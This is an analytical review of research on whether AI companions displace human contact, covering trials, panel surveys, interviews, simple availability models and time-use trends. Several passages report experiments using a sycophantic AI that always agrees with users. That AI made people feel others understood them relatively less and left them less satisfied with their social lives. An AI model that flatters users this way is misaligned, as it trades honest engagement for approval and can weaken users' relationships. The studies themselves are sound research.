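None of these trials gave people much time with an AI companion. Five minutes a day for four weeks is a little over two hours in total, and ten minutes a day for three weeks is three and a half hours. Someone who talks to an AI companion for an hour a day spends 28 hours in four weeks. The trials are therefore poor tests of whether heavy use takes up time that people would have spent with friends. If short daily conversations did make people in the French trial see less of their friends and family, lost time is unlikely to be the main reason. A change in their mood or in how much they wanted company seems more plausible.

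The trials also assigned AI companions to people who mostly hadn't chosen them, so large benefits or harms among the minority who would seek one out may not show up in the average. Year-long panel studies follow people who did choose one, but they lack a randomized comparison group.

### Friends and norms

Even a much longer trial could miss effects on other people. If a woman in the French trial skipped dinner with her sister, the researchers would have recorded that she ate alone, but not how her sister spent the evening. Researchers could fix this by also questioning participants' friends and relatives.

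Changes in norms are harder to detect. A trial measures the difference between its groups, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. Suppose having an AI companion reduces a person's human contact by 10 minutes a week, and everyone loses another minute for each tenth of their friends who have one, because those friends call less often.

In both groups of a trial, a tenth of each participant's friends might have AI companions. Participants with a companion would lose 11 minutes and those without one would lose 1, so the researchers would correctly report a difference of 10. But if everybody had a companion, each person would lose 20 minutes, twice what the trial measured.

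A trial could also make the loss to society as a whole look larger than it is, because participants' friends and relatives may find other company.

Researchers could study these spillovers by randomising whole schools or care homes, where many people know one another, and surveying everyone in them, including people who never use an AI companion. They would still need to wait long enough for habits to change, which could take years.

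## What happens to people who choose an AI companion and keep using it?

Among people who choose to use AI, those who rely on it for company tend to report lower well-being and see less of other people. Lonely people are more likely to turn to AI in the first place, which explains part of the difference. Year-long studies suggest that using AI may also make some people lonelier, but it is hard to say how much of the difference it caused.

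### Which comes first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

The best attempt to answer this is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), which followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), the researchers sent out four surveys, four months apart, and 979 people completed all of them. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had recently used a chatbot socially. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people may not have had anything like an AI relationship.

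People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes in the next, four months later. People who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey.

The results were different for a broader measure of how socially connected people felt. Those who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection. In Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure captures something more stable, closer to a person's self-image, which a few months of chatting would be unlikely to change. This is plausible, but the result for isolation could also be a fluke. It rests on a single question, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Researchers who look for patterns, rather than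 testing a prediction they fixed in advance, are more likely to find one by chance.

Even if the order is right, something else could have caused both changes. Suppose a man's hearing is slowly getting worse. In March he finds typing to a chatbot easier than phoning his brother, and by July he feels cut off from everyone. He started using the chatbot first, but he might have felt just as cut off without it.

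The researchers could rule out some more obvious explanations because they asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent. On average, people didn't use social chatbots more after any of these events, even though they felt less connected after a breakup. Some people with AI partners do say that a breakup led to the relationship.

Reddit posts show similarly mixed signs. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues used a quasi-experiment, which imitates a trial without random assignment. They found that AI companion users came to write more about other people, but also used more language associated with loneliness and suicidal thoughts. People may well download a companion app when their lives are already getting worse, and a quasi-experiment can't fully rule out that explanation.

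### Does sustained use reduce time with other people?

In their year-long study of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues tested a more specific account of how AI companions might do harm. In this account, people who use a chatbot heavily keep doing so, which leaves them less time to see others in person and so lowers their well-being.

The first step has good support. Of the 439 people who answered both surveys, 331 were still using chatbots at the second, while about a quarter had stopped. Those who had used them more intensively at the start were more likely to continue. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbot as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217.

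The evidence for the other steps is weaker. The table gives the associations at the second survey in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people typically differ from the average.

| Measure of chatbot use | Link with in-person time | Link with well-being through in-person time | Remaining link with well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
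| Telling the chatbot personal things | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The numbers in the second column come from multiplying two links. A person whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of in-person time went with a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations in well-being. Their product is 0.024, or about a fortieth of a standard deviation, which is too small a difference to notice in a friend.

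The estimates don't really support the claim in the paper's abstract that the links between chatbot use and well-being are mainly due to lower in-person contact. In-person time accounts for only about 30% of the total link for each measure. The remaining link wasn't statistically significant for any measure, so it could be zero, or it could be larger than the table's estimate.

A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so the lack of contact may have come before the heavy chatbot use. The question also covered time with classmates and colleagues, so someone who had started working from home would report much less contact. If that person also began chatting to an AI at lunchtime, the data would make it look as if the AI had replaced human contact.

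Surveying people twice, a year apart, gives only limited help in working out whether chatbot use affects well-being. Once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use, chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. When they replaced current use with simulated values for earlier in the year, the link with well-being became weaker the further back they went. Only recent use may matter, but we'd see the same pattern if people who had a bad year ended it using chatbots more.

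The second survey is also missing nearly 63% of the original participants, mostly because they had left Prolific, the paid-survey website where the researchers recruited them. Those who had used chatbots intensively and those with higher well-being were less likely to return. The study would make heavy use look worse than it is if many of the missing people were still heavy users and doing well, or better than it is if many had become miserable and stopped answering surveys. The researchers used data from the first survey to adjust for people's chances of returning, but no adjustment can show what happened to the missing people afterwards.

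### Which users are worse off?

An earlier survey of Character.AI users suggests that why people use a chatbot matters more than how much they use it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults once for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). The 12% who said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots reported lower well-being than the rest. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots more intensively and those who were more willing to tell chatbots personal things.

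These last two findings come from only about 130 people. The researchers also looked at everyone who described their chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner", about half the sample. This group had lower well-being too, but the gap no longer clearly depended on intensity or openness.

Overall, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being. This may be partly because the measure of intensity included time spent as well as whether people were proud to tell others about their chatbot use and would be sorry to lose it. Happy people may be more willing to say they are proud of a hobby.

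Users with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The researchers found no clear sign that companionship use had a better or worse association with well-being for these users, though the estimate was imprecise. They might have been expected to benefit more because they have less human company to lose. Having people to confide in predicted well-being much more strongly than using a chatbot for company did.

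Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) gives a gloomier account, linking intense use by people with small social networks to poor well-being. People with small networks did report lower well-being overall. But in the *Nature Human Behaviour* study's own estimates, the heavy users among them reported higher well-being than the light users, and this difference was larger than among people with many close ties. The same estimates also show that close ties made less difference to the well-being of heavy users. The researchers emphasise this pattern and suggest that heavy use might weaken the benefits of human relationships. A single survey can't tell us whether it does, or whether chatbots partly make up for missing friends.

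About 60% of the participants were in a romantic relationship, and single participants used chatbots for companionship slightly less than the others did.

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, looked for different types of user instead of averaging across everyone. They reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talked to AI for social purposes. Respondents averaged about 5.5 hours a week with their AI companion, or roughly 47 minutes a day, compared with five or ten minutes a day in most of the randomised trials. Three-quarters of the respondents used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

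A statistical method sorted the users into five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people with an intimate bond. Users who felt closer to the AI also tended to find it more useful, so they didn't divide neatly into those who wanted a friend and those who wanted an assistant. People could have a deep bond with an AI without believing it had a mind.

Users with closer bonds were much more likely to feel that their need for care, closeness and belonging was being met, but the groups differed only slightly in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI may satisfy an immediate need without resolving a person's disconnection from other people. Another possible explanation, more favourable to AI companions, is that lonelier people form closer bonds with AI and get enough relief to end up about as lonely as everybody else.

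Interviews suggest that average differences may also be small because AI partners affect people differently. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community for romance with AI. They argue that an AI partner intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in, so some people benefit, some are harmed and some are largely unaffected. This theory is hard to test from interviews, because someone who was doing well before they met their AI partner and is still doing well fits it even if the AI made no difference.

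### Comparing people with an AI

Several of the 16 young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* described how an AI companion had made human company less appealing.

One man treated Grok, xAI's chatbot, as a perfect model and compared it with "the imperfect models, which are human beings". He said the comparison made people's bad qualities easier to notice and helped him judge them. Another man had begun to wish for a partner who was "a little more obedient", because he had created his AI partner himself and she accepted him unconditionally. He knew this wasn't realistic but still wanted it.

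One woman with a boyfriend had started taking her troubles to her AI companion first. Talking to it made her less interested in talking to him, and she called him "probably the biggest victim of that", though she didn't think it was a big problem. The researchers didn't interview the boyfriend, who might disagree. Another woman said that after such an ideal relationship with an AI, she could probably accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family. The AI might affect what she expects from a marriage without making her less likely to marry.

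People who get used to receiving comfort may also become worse at giving it. One student said that after so much validation from a chatbot, she found it difficult to comfort someone who was having a hard time. This kind of harm would mainly affect her friends.

We can learn from these accounts how an AI could make people seem tiring, but not how often it happens. The researchers recruited people who had been in romantic relationships with AI, partly through online communities devoted to companion apps. Someone who chats with ChatGPT for company twice a week may never compare it with people. Some participants had turned to AI because their families or partners had treated them badly, so they may already have had a low opinion of human company.

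### Users who say it helped

Other participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said the relationship had improved how they treated people. One man, whose former girlfriend hadn't liked him talking to anyone, said his AI companion encouraged him to live his own life and had made him a better boyfriend for the future. A woman said she had learned to tell a partner when she was upset instead of keeping it in until she exploded. The student who found it harder to comfort people also said she had become more patient when others lashed out at her.

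Higher expectations of partners aren't always harmful. After talking to a chatbot that listened, one woman realised that her former boyfriend hadn't, and decided to look for someone who would. If higher expectations keep people out of bad relationships, there might be fewer couples but happier ones.

The effects can also change over time. One young woman stopped joining calls with her friends and spent her evenings texting her AI companion until she fell asleep. She later ended the relationship because she missed doing things together in person. Soon afterwards she started college and made many friends. She credits the AI's pep talks, and thinks she would have felt too awkward to approach these people without them. A survey taken during the relationship would have found that the AI was taking time away from her friends, but might have found a benefit if taken a few months later.

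Other users drifted away from their AI companions when they needed them less. One woman who had started using the app after a breakup deleted it about two months later, when she was spending more time with friends. This is another case of reverse causation, with a better social life leading to less AI use. But five of the seven participants who broke up with their AI companions went back to them.

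Self-reports like these may be too generous, because people often like to think that something they spent months on was good for them. Some experimental evidence supports a narrower benefit. In a study described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. Those who had practised were more likely to go on to have the conversation. Dunn, who worked on the study, thinks practising mainly helped people work out how to begin.

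### How much displacement is likely, and for whom?

The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough upper estimate of the difference in in-person time for Character.AI users. People reported that time on a six-step scale, where moving from "1–2 hours" a day to "2–3 hours" adds about an hour. If their answers varied about as much as their answers about chatbot time, with a standard deviation of around 1.4 steps, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations would be about a quarter of a step. For someone who sees people for a couple of hours a day, that is roughly 15 minutes a day, or an hour and three-quarters a week. For someone who sees people for less than an hour a day, it would be closer to five or ten minutes a day.

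This estimate compares users one standard deviation apart in how intensively they use chatbots, and it assumes that the chatbot caused the whole difference. The true effect is probably smaller, since people with little company also seek out AI. But it is probably not zero for everyone, because people randomly assigned to use AI more in the French and American trials also had slightly less in-person contact. The estimate could still be too high or too low because some participants dropped out and the measurements were crude.

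AI companions most plausibly displace time with other people among those who use them for long stretches every day and treat them as their main confidant. People with few friends or relatives to confide in are more likely to use AI this way, but they may also have less human contact to lose. These studies give little reason to expect that people who use AI for company only now and then will spend noticeably less time with others.

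## How could relationships that please each user leave a society worse off?

An AI companion can leave its user better off and the user's friends worse off, because the friends lose some of the user's company and get nothing in return. The loss could grow if clubs and other groups disband, if users start to expect their friends to be as patient as software, or if people get less practice at friendship. Researchers have some evidence on how AI changes the way its users spend their time, what they expect and what they prefer. They don't yet seem to have measured how much company the users' friends lose, whether any groups have disbanded because of AI, or whether users' social skills decline.

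Suppose Maya and Tom usually spend Thursday evenings together. After allowing for the effort of going out, each rates an evening together at 7 and an evening alone at 3. Maya then gets a chatbot and rates an evening with it at 8. She stays in and gains 1 point, while Tom spends the evening alone and loses 4. Their combined score falls by 3, but a survey of chatbot users would record only Maya's gain.

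If Tom gets a chatbot and likes it just as much, he and Maya both score 8 and are better off than when they met. So fewer meetings don't automatically make society worse off. For that to happen, somebody has to miss the company, or there has to be a harm that neither of them notices that evening. For example, after a year of Thursdays at home, Tom might not feel able to ask Maya for a lift to the hospital.

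### Friends become harder to reach

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how the losses could add up. Two people meet only if both are available, and everyone starts with an availability of 1, their normal level. The amount of contact between two people is one person's availability multiplied by the other's.

Now suppose 30% of people get an AI companion and cut their availability by 20%, to 0.8. Mean availability falls to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. If people meet at random, the results are:

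- A non-user has 1 × 0.94 = 0.94 of their former contact, a loss of 6%.
- A user has 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.75, a loss of about 25%.
- Across everyone, contact falls to 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.88, a loss of about 12%.

Someone who used to spend ten hours a week with friends would now spend 9.4 hours if they didn't use AI and 7.5 if they did.

Counting only the users' own withdrawal would give a total loss of 30% × 20% = 6%, half the true figure. A randomised trial could lead to the same mistake, because it would miss the 6% that non-users lost.

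The model assumes that people don't look for other company when a friend stays in, that users and non-users mix freely, and that users turn down invitations as well as making fewer of them. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change.

| Version of the model | Non-users lose | Users lose | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 6% | 25% | 12% |
| People replace half the meetings they miss because a friend is unavailable | 3% | 22% | 9% |
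| People replace all of those meetings | 0% | 20% | 6% |
| Users are friends only with other users | 0% | 36% | 11% |
| Users suggest 20% fewer meetings but never turn one down | 3% | 13% | 6% |
| AI mostly fills hours spent alone, so users' availability falls by only 5% | 1.5% | 6% | 3% |

Whether people can find new company makes a large difference. If Maya stays in and Tom calls someone else whose friend has also stayed in, neither he nor that person loses an evening. Finding someone else is easy in a student hall and much harder for a new parent or a widower in a village. What the AI replaces matters even more, as the last row shows.

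The basic model's numbers are also much larger than current evidence supports. About one in ten American adult internet users seems to have an AI relationship. The year-long study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a heavier user who would otherwise have two hours of company a day might lose at most about 15 minutes of it, or 12.5%. With these figures, total contact falls by 2.5%, and non-users lose a little over 1% of theirs, or about a minute and a half out of two hours a day. Nobody would notice that, but the loss would grow if more people used AI companions or spent more time on them.

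### Groups need a minimum number of people

Two friends can meet whenever they are both free, but a football match or a choir needs a certain number of people to turn up. A small fall in attendance can therefore cause a much larger rise in cancellations.

A group of 14 people plays five-a-side football every week and needs ten players. If each person independently turns up 85% of the time, too few come about 5% of the time, or two or three weeks a year. If attendance falls to 80%, they cancel 13% of the time, or almost seven weeks a year. That is a drop in attendance of only about 6%, the same as the drop in mean availability in the basic model. But cancellations nearly triple, and everyone who turned up on those days loses a match.

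The group could solve this by recruiting. With 16 members and 80% attendance, it would cancel less than 3% of the time, which is less often than before anyone got a chatbot. Groups that can't easily replace people, such as the parents at a small school, are more vulnerable.

A group can also collapse when each person's decision depends on how many others still turn up. Imagine a weekly evening at a village hall that 15 people attend:

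- Five come every week, whatever happens.
- Five come only if at least 12 people came the week before.
- Five come only if at least 14 people came the week before.

Turnout is stable at 15, because that is enough to bring everyone back. Then two people from the last group start staying in with an AI companion. Turnout falls to 13, so the other three in that group stop coming. That leaves ten, which is too few for the second group, and the week after that only the five regulars are left.

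After two people changed their habits, attendance at the evening fell by ten. If those two gave up their AI companions, attendance would not recover, because they would still wait for 14 people to come before coming themselves. Nine people would have to return in the same week to restore the old turnout.

The group is stable at either 15 people or five, and losing two people is enough to move it from the first to the second. Had only one person dropped out, turnout would have held at 14. The result also depends on how many others people want there. If everyone were willing to come as long as ten others had, losing two people would not drive anyone else away. Members of real groups can also talk to one another, and a few phone calls might bring people back. So thresholds make a sudden decline possible, but we can't say how likely it is without knowing how people in actual groups decide.

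### Is this like the trap of social media?

Many people use social media partly because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested whether some users would rather social media didn't exist. They ran real-money experiments with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023.

Students who used TikTok said they would need to be paid an average of $55 to turn off their own account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. For Instagram, the average was $47. But users were willing to pay for a shutdown that covered every participating student at their university, including themselves, by an average of $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram.

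Together, the two answers give an estimate of how much being left out hurts users, in dollars. Quitting TikTok while everyone else stays makes the average user $55 worse off than now, and quitting along with everyone else makes them $24 better off. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore about $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. For Instagram, the difference is $53. Students may keep using an app they wish would go away because quitting alone would be worse. The researchers call this a product market trap.

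There is also evidence that the platforms harmed students who weren't on them. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues' policy brief on the experiments, reports that 83% of TikTok non-users and 56% of Instagram non-users would pay something for the shutdown.

The evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok, where 60% of users would pay for everyone to leave, than for Instagram, where 46% would. A month's break together may also be more appealing than losing an app for good, since according to the brief only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. The students had volunteered for a study that might involve giving up social media, so they may have liked it less than most. They also put the chance that the Instagram shutdown would happen at only about 45%, which probably weakened the Instagram result, since those who thought a shutdown more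 likely were more eager for it.

AI companions are different because nobody misses out socially by lacking one. A student without Instagram may not hear about a party, but one without an AI companion misses nothing that her friends would have shared with her, since their conversations with AI are private. In the experiments, by contrast, fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for staying on platforms they wished they could shut down. It was the main reason for 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok.

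Tom could still feel some pressure to get a chatbot, since Maya's absence leaves him alone on Thursdays. But that pressure is only as strong as the loss of company, and in the basic model non-users lose just 6%. He may also get a chatbot because he likes it, in which case he isn't trapped. To find out whether AI companion users are trapped, researchers could ask them the same two questions: how much they would want to be paid to stop, and whether they would pay for everyone around them to stop too.

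Looking at one person at a time can be misleading. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban made everyone leave TikTok at once than if only they left. The same could be true of giving up AI. In the basic model, a user who gives up her AI companion while others keep theirs sees people 25% more. If everyone gives theirs up, she sees people 33% more, because her friends are more available too. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues could detect only the gain from one person giving up AI while others keep using it.

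### Do people start to expect more of their friends?

Friends are sometimes distracted or tired, and sometimes they disagree with you. If Maya gets used to an AI that always listens and takes her side, her friend Tom may seem like harder work even though he hasn't changed.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested a version of this in a single session. They had 592 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one, and then imagine discussing it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need a little more effort to make the other person understand them (0.18 standard deviations). The difference was slightly larger when they imagined a friend or relative rather than a partner.

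Their three-week trial suggests why people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social lives. People with the neutral AI felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. People with the sycophantic AI felt almost as well understood by it as by other people, with a gap of only 0.13 points. They didn't feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did, but they seemed to enjoy human company a little less because the AI came closer to matching how well other people understood them.

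An AI that takes users' side might also turn them against their friends. But in a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more.

Many people prefer an AI that agrees with them. When 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, 55% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best than to say it gave the best advice.

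People's preferences about whom to confide in can shift too. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, looked again at the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. Among participants assigned to talk about personal matters, the preference for discussing personal issues with a person fell by 10.3%, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. The changes were smaller among participants who could talk about anything and negligible among those given impersonal topics.

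The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices steer later ones. Someone asks ChatGPT to help with a tense email and mentions how upset she is. It responds well, so she thinks better of it as a listener and goes back the next time she is upset. A friend who might have comforted her doesn't get the chance, and turning to that friend later feels harder.

The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the conversations probably caused the shift in preferences. It is less clear that people acted on their new preferences, since the assigned topics had no significant effect on how much time they spent with others.

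For expectations to change across a society, they also have to spread from users to other people. Teixeira and colleagues argue that this happens as people adapt to one another in conversation. Tom might learn to keep his doubts to himself because Maya no longer likes disagreement, and then do the same with his other friends. None of these experiments followed the users' friends, so this part of the argument is still a prediction. People could also pick up good habits this way, such as listening more patiently.

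### Do people lose the skills of friendship?

People may also get worse at friendship if they practise it less. According to a page from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University on communication researcher Renwen Zhang's work (NTU, 2026), overly agreeable AI may weaken empathy and the ability to see another person's point of view. Shi and colleagues suggest that people who take their troubles to AI will have fewer chances to practise the skills that close relationships need.

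This is plausible, but most adults would lose little practice. Someone who spends two hours a day with other people gets about 730 hours of practice a year. Losing 6% of that would mean 44 fewer hours, and it's hard to believe that this would make an adult forget how to apologise. The risk seems greater for teenagers, who are still learning, and for people who withdraw almost completely from others.

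What people practise with each other could matter more than how much time they spend together. Maya might still see Tom every week but take every difficult subject to the chatbot, so the two of them never learn how to settle an argument.

The trials offer little direct evidence either way. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic AI had no significant effect on intellectual humility, which includes being willing to admit that one might be wrong. Intellectual humility is related to handling disagreement well, but measuring it doesn't test social skill. A better test would compare how well people comfort a friend or settle a real disagreement before and after months of using an AI companion.

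### Would the people with the fewest friends lose most?

*How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, a paper published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026, argues that AI companions will help people who already have plenty of company and harm those who don't. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, researchers in Singapore, wrote the paper. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes their argument.

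The researchers expect people with strong family ties and friendships to use AI as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation or to calm down while waiting for a friend to be free. People who are isolated or can't get mental health care are more likely to use AI as a substitute for human support. If they then lose social skills through lack of practice, they find it harder to make friends and rely on AI even more. The researchers call this a "rich-get-richer" pattern, a phrase Robert Kraut and his colleagues used in 2002 for a similar finding about the early internet.

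They also borrow the idea from safety science that serious harm happens when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. They consider governance the weakest layer because most countries regulate AI companions as ordinary consumer apps. Their proposals include limits on emotionally manipulative features, compulsory procedures for users in crisis, and more support for meeting people offline.

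The paper presents a framework based on earlier studies, with no new trial. Surveys support part of it, finding that people with fewer confidants are more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The availability model adds another reason for concern, because people with few friends are more affected by what each friend does. If 30% of people are users, a non-user with two friends has a 9% chance that both are users, and if they are, she loses 20% of her contact. For someone with ten friends, the chance that all of them are users is practically zero.

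In a test they had planned in advance, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of sycophantic AI were no larger among people with weaker social ties. This counts against the idea that isolated people are more sensitive to such an AI. The study couldn't show whether they would use it more, because the researchers decided how often everyone talked to it.

Isolated people may also have more to gain. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 study of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 90% of whom were lonely. Thirty said, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study can't show what would have happened without the app, but if even some of these accounts are right, Replika greatly benefited people with little other support.

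AI companions could widen inequality in human contact while narrowing inequality in well-being. A man who has one hour of human company a week might get an AI companion, lose half of that hour, and enjoy his evenings much more than before. The argument that AI companions increase inequality is more convincing if the enjoyment fades or if he later wants friends and can't make them.

### Benefits that spread to other people

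AI companions could also free up time for the people around their users. A woman who phones her lonely father for an hour every night might phone for half an hour if he has an AI to talk to, and spend the other half hour with her friends. If one person in ten in the basic model is a non-user who becomes 20% more available for this reason, mean availability rises from 0.94 to 0.96, and the total loss of contact falls from about 12% to 8%.

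AI companions may also give friends a break. In *The Economist*'s *My boyfriend is a model*, a user, Ms Jiao, says that friends don't want to be "perpetual dustbins for dumping negative emotions". The article also reports that some people credit AI companions with improving their marriages by teaching them to communicate better. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) describes a similar use of AI as "training wheels" for socialising. If people then see more of each other, their friends and partners benefit too.

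These are mostly anecdotes, and users may not be the best judges of whether their spouses are happier. But many accounts of harm have the same weaknesses.

It is also hard to tell whether friends and family are relieved or lose something when they hear less about someone's problems. Shi and colleagues point out that people often become close by sharing their feelings and asking for support, so a friend who no longer hears about Maya's problems might feel relieved or shut out. In the single-session experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed their situation enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. If that leads a man to call his tired sister less, she may be glad to skip another call about the same argument with his boss, but both of them lose something if she doesn't find out that his marriage is in trouble.

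## Have people's ties to one another weakened, and since when?

People in the United States and much of Europe spend less time together than they did twenty years ago. Well before then, American clubs had lost members and Americans had lost trust in one another. It is less clear that people have fewer close friends, and loneliness hasn't risen steadily. AI companions can't have started most of these declines, which began before such companions were common.

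These five measures can move separately. A woman who leaves a choir, for example, may keep all her friends.

### Time with other people

The clearest evidence comes from time diaries, in which phone interviewers ask people to go through the previous day, activity by activity. In 2025, Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 35 minutes a day socialising in person, down from 41 minutes in 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) puts the figure at 45 minutes twenty years ago.

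The recent fall in time spent socialising seems to come from people socialising on fewer days. On an average day in 2025, 30% of people socialised, compared with 38% in 2015. Those who did spent about 1.9 hours on it in 2025 and about 1.8 hours in 2015 (the average of 41 minutes across everyone, divided by 38%), so people haven't been spending less time on the days they socialise.

The 2025 figure is based on about 6,100 interviews, with no diaries for six weeks in the autumn because of a government shutdown. The survey also defines "socialising" narrowly, counting dinner with friends as eating and watching a film with them as television. People could therefore socialise less by this measure and still see their friends as much as before.

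Researchers can get around this by counting all the time people spent with other people, whatever they were doing. Kannan and Veazie's *US trends in social isolation, social engagement, and companionship* (2022) does this for 2003 to 2020, and Atalay's *A twenty-first century of solitude?* (2024) does it for 2003 to 2022. The table shows how much had changed before the pandemic. The first row uses approximate values from a chart of Kannan and Veazie's results in *National Trends for Social Connection*, published by the US health department (HHS). The other rows are from Atalay and leave out sleep, grooming and paid work.

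| Measure | 2003 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day with friends | 60 | 36 | 20 | – |
| Share of time spent alone | 43.5% | 48.7% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| Share of time with people from other households | 21.9% | 17.3% | – | 14.3% |

Time with friends fell by 40 minutes a day between 2003 and 2020, and 24 minutes of that decline came before the pandemic, by 2019. Most of those 24 minutes were lost after 2013, when people still spent about 55 minutes a day with friends. More than four-fifths of the increase in time spent alone up to 2022 also came before the pandemic.

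But the pandemic may have had a lasting effect on visits between households. People spent a smaller share of their time with people from other households in 2022 than in 2019. Atalay's categories cover about 11 hours a day, so the whole fall since 2003 is roughly 50 minutes a day.

Older people spend more time alone, so average time alone would rise in an ageing population even if nobody changed their habits. Peng and Bauldry (2025), in *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones*, tried to separate the effects of age and generation from changes that affected everyone. They estimate that the changes affecting everyone added 42 minutes a day of time alone for women and 25 for men between 2003 and 2022, with the rise speeding up in the mid-2010s. The estimated difference by age is larger, with a woman of 79 spending about 160 minutes a day more alone than a woman of 35. Their method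 requires an assumption about age, and they assumed that people spend the least time alone at about 35.

The longest American data series begins in 1965. *Unmarried and Increasingly Alone* (Rinderknecht, Negraia and colleagues, 2026) found that people aged 19 to 65 spent 58 minutes of their leisure time alone each day in 1965, 100 minutes in 2003 and 119 minutes in 2018. About two-thirds of the increase came before 2003, when there were no smartphones and little social media.

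It was also very uneven. After adjusting for changes in the population, Rinderknecht and colleagues found that solitary leisure grew by 118 minutes a day among unmarried people living alone and by 40 minutes among everyone else. Leisure with other people fell by 41 minutes in the first group and hardly changed in the second. The first group, whose leisure changed most, also grew from 7% to 21% of the population.

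Young Americans have lost the most socialising time. Pandey reports that 15- to 24-year-olds cut their socialising from an hour a day to 35 minutes over twenty years. That is about the same as people aged 65 and over, who averaged 34 minutes a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). Kannan and Veazie also found that young people's time with friends fell steeply, and that social contact declined more steeply among men than among women.

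Europe shows a similar decline. For its 2025 report on social connection, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared surveys from 21 European members in 2006, 2015 and 2022. Daily face-to-face contact with friends and family fell each time, while contact by phone and online rose. The Star's *Young and old are feeling alone* (2025) reports that the share of 16- to 24-year-olds in daily contact with friends fell from 44% in 2015 to 36% in 2022. The share had fallen by nine points between 2006 and 2015, so the yearly pace was about the same in both periods, even though the later one included the pandemic.

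Young Europeans may be making up for some of this online. American diaries capture that kind of contact poorly. In Atalay's analysis, someone on a two-hour video call with her sister counts as alone.

### Did Americans lose their confidants?

In 1985 and 2004, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked people to name those with whom they had discussed "matters important to you" in the past six months. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2006), in *Social Isolation in America*, found that the average number of names fell from 2.94 to 2.08, and the share of people who named nobody rose from 10% to almost 25%.

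They warned that the survey might have overestimated the number of isolated people. Its staff later found 41 people whom they had wrongly recorded as naming nobody. Correcting this and the weighting changed the shares to 8% and 23%, so isolation had still nearly tripled.

Fischer (2009), in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks*, argued that the increase in people naming no confidant probably resulted from the way researchers collected the data. Other questions in the same survey showed no comparable increase. In 2002, only 5% of people had nobody outside their home and workplace with whom they felt close enough to discuss personal problems. Of the people who supposedly named no confidant in 2004, 80% said they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives.

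The increase also appeared among people who were very unlikely to be isolated. In 2004, 22% of married people named nobody, although they could have named their spouse. Fischer picked out 88 people who were married, had postgraduate degrees and had struck the interviewer as friendly, and 18% of them named nobody. In the 1980s surveys, all 102 such people had named someone.

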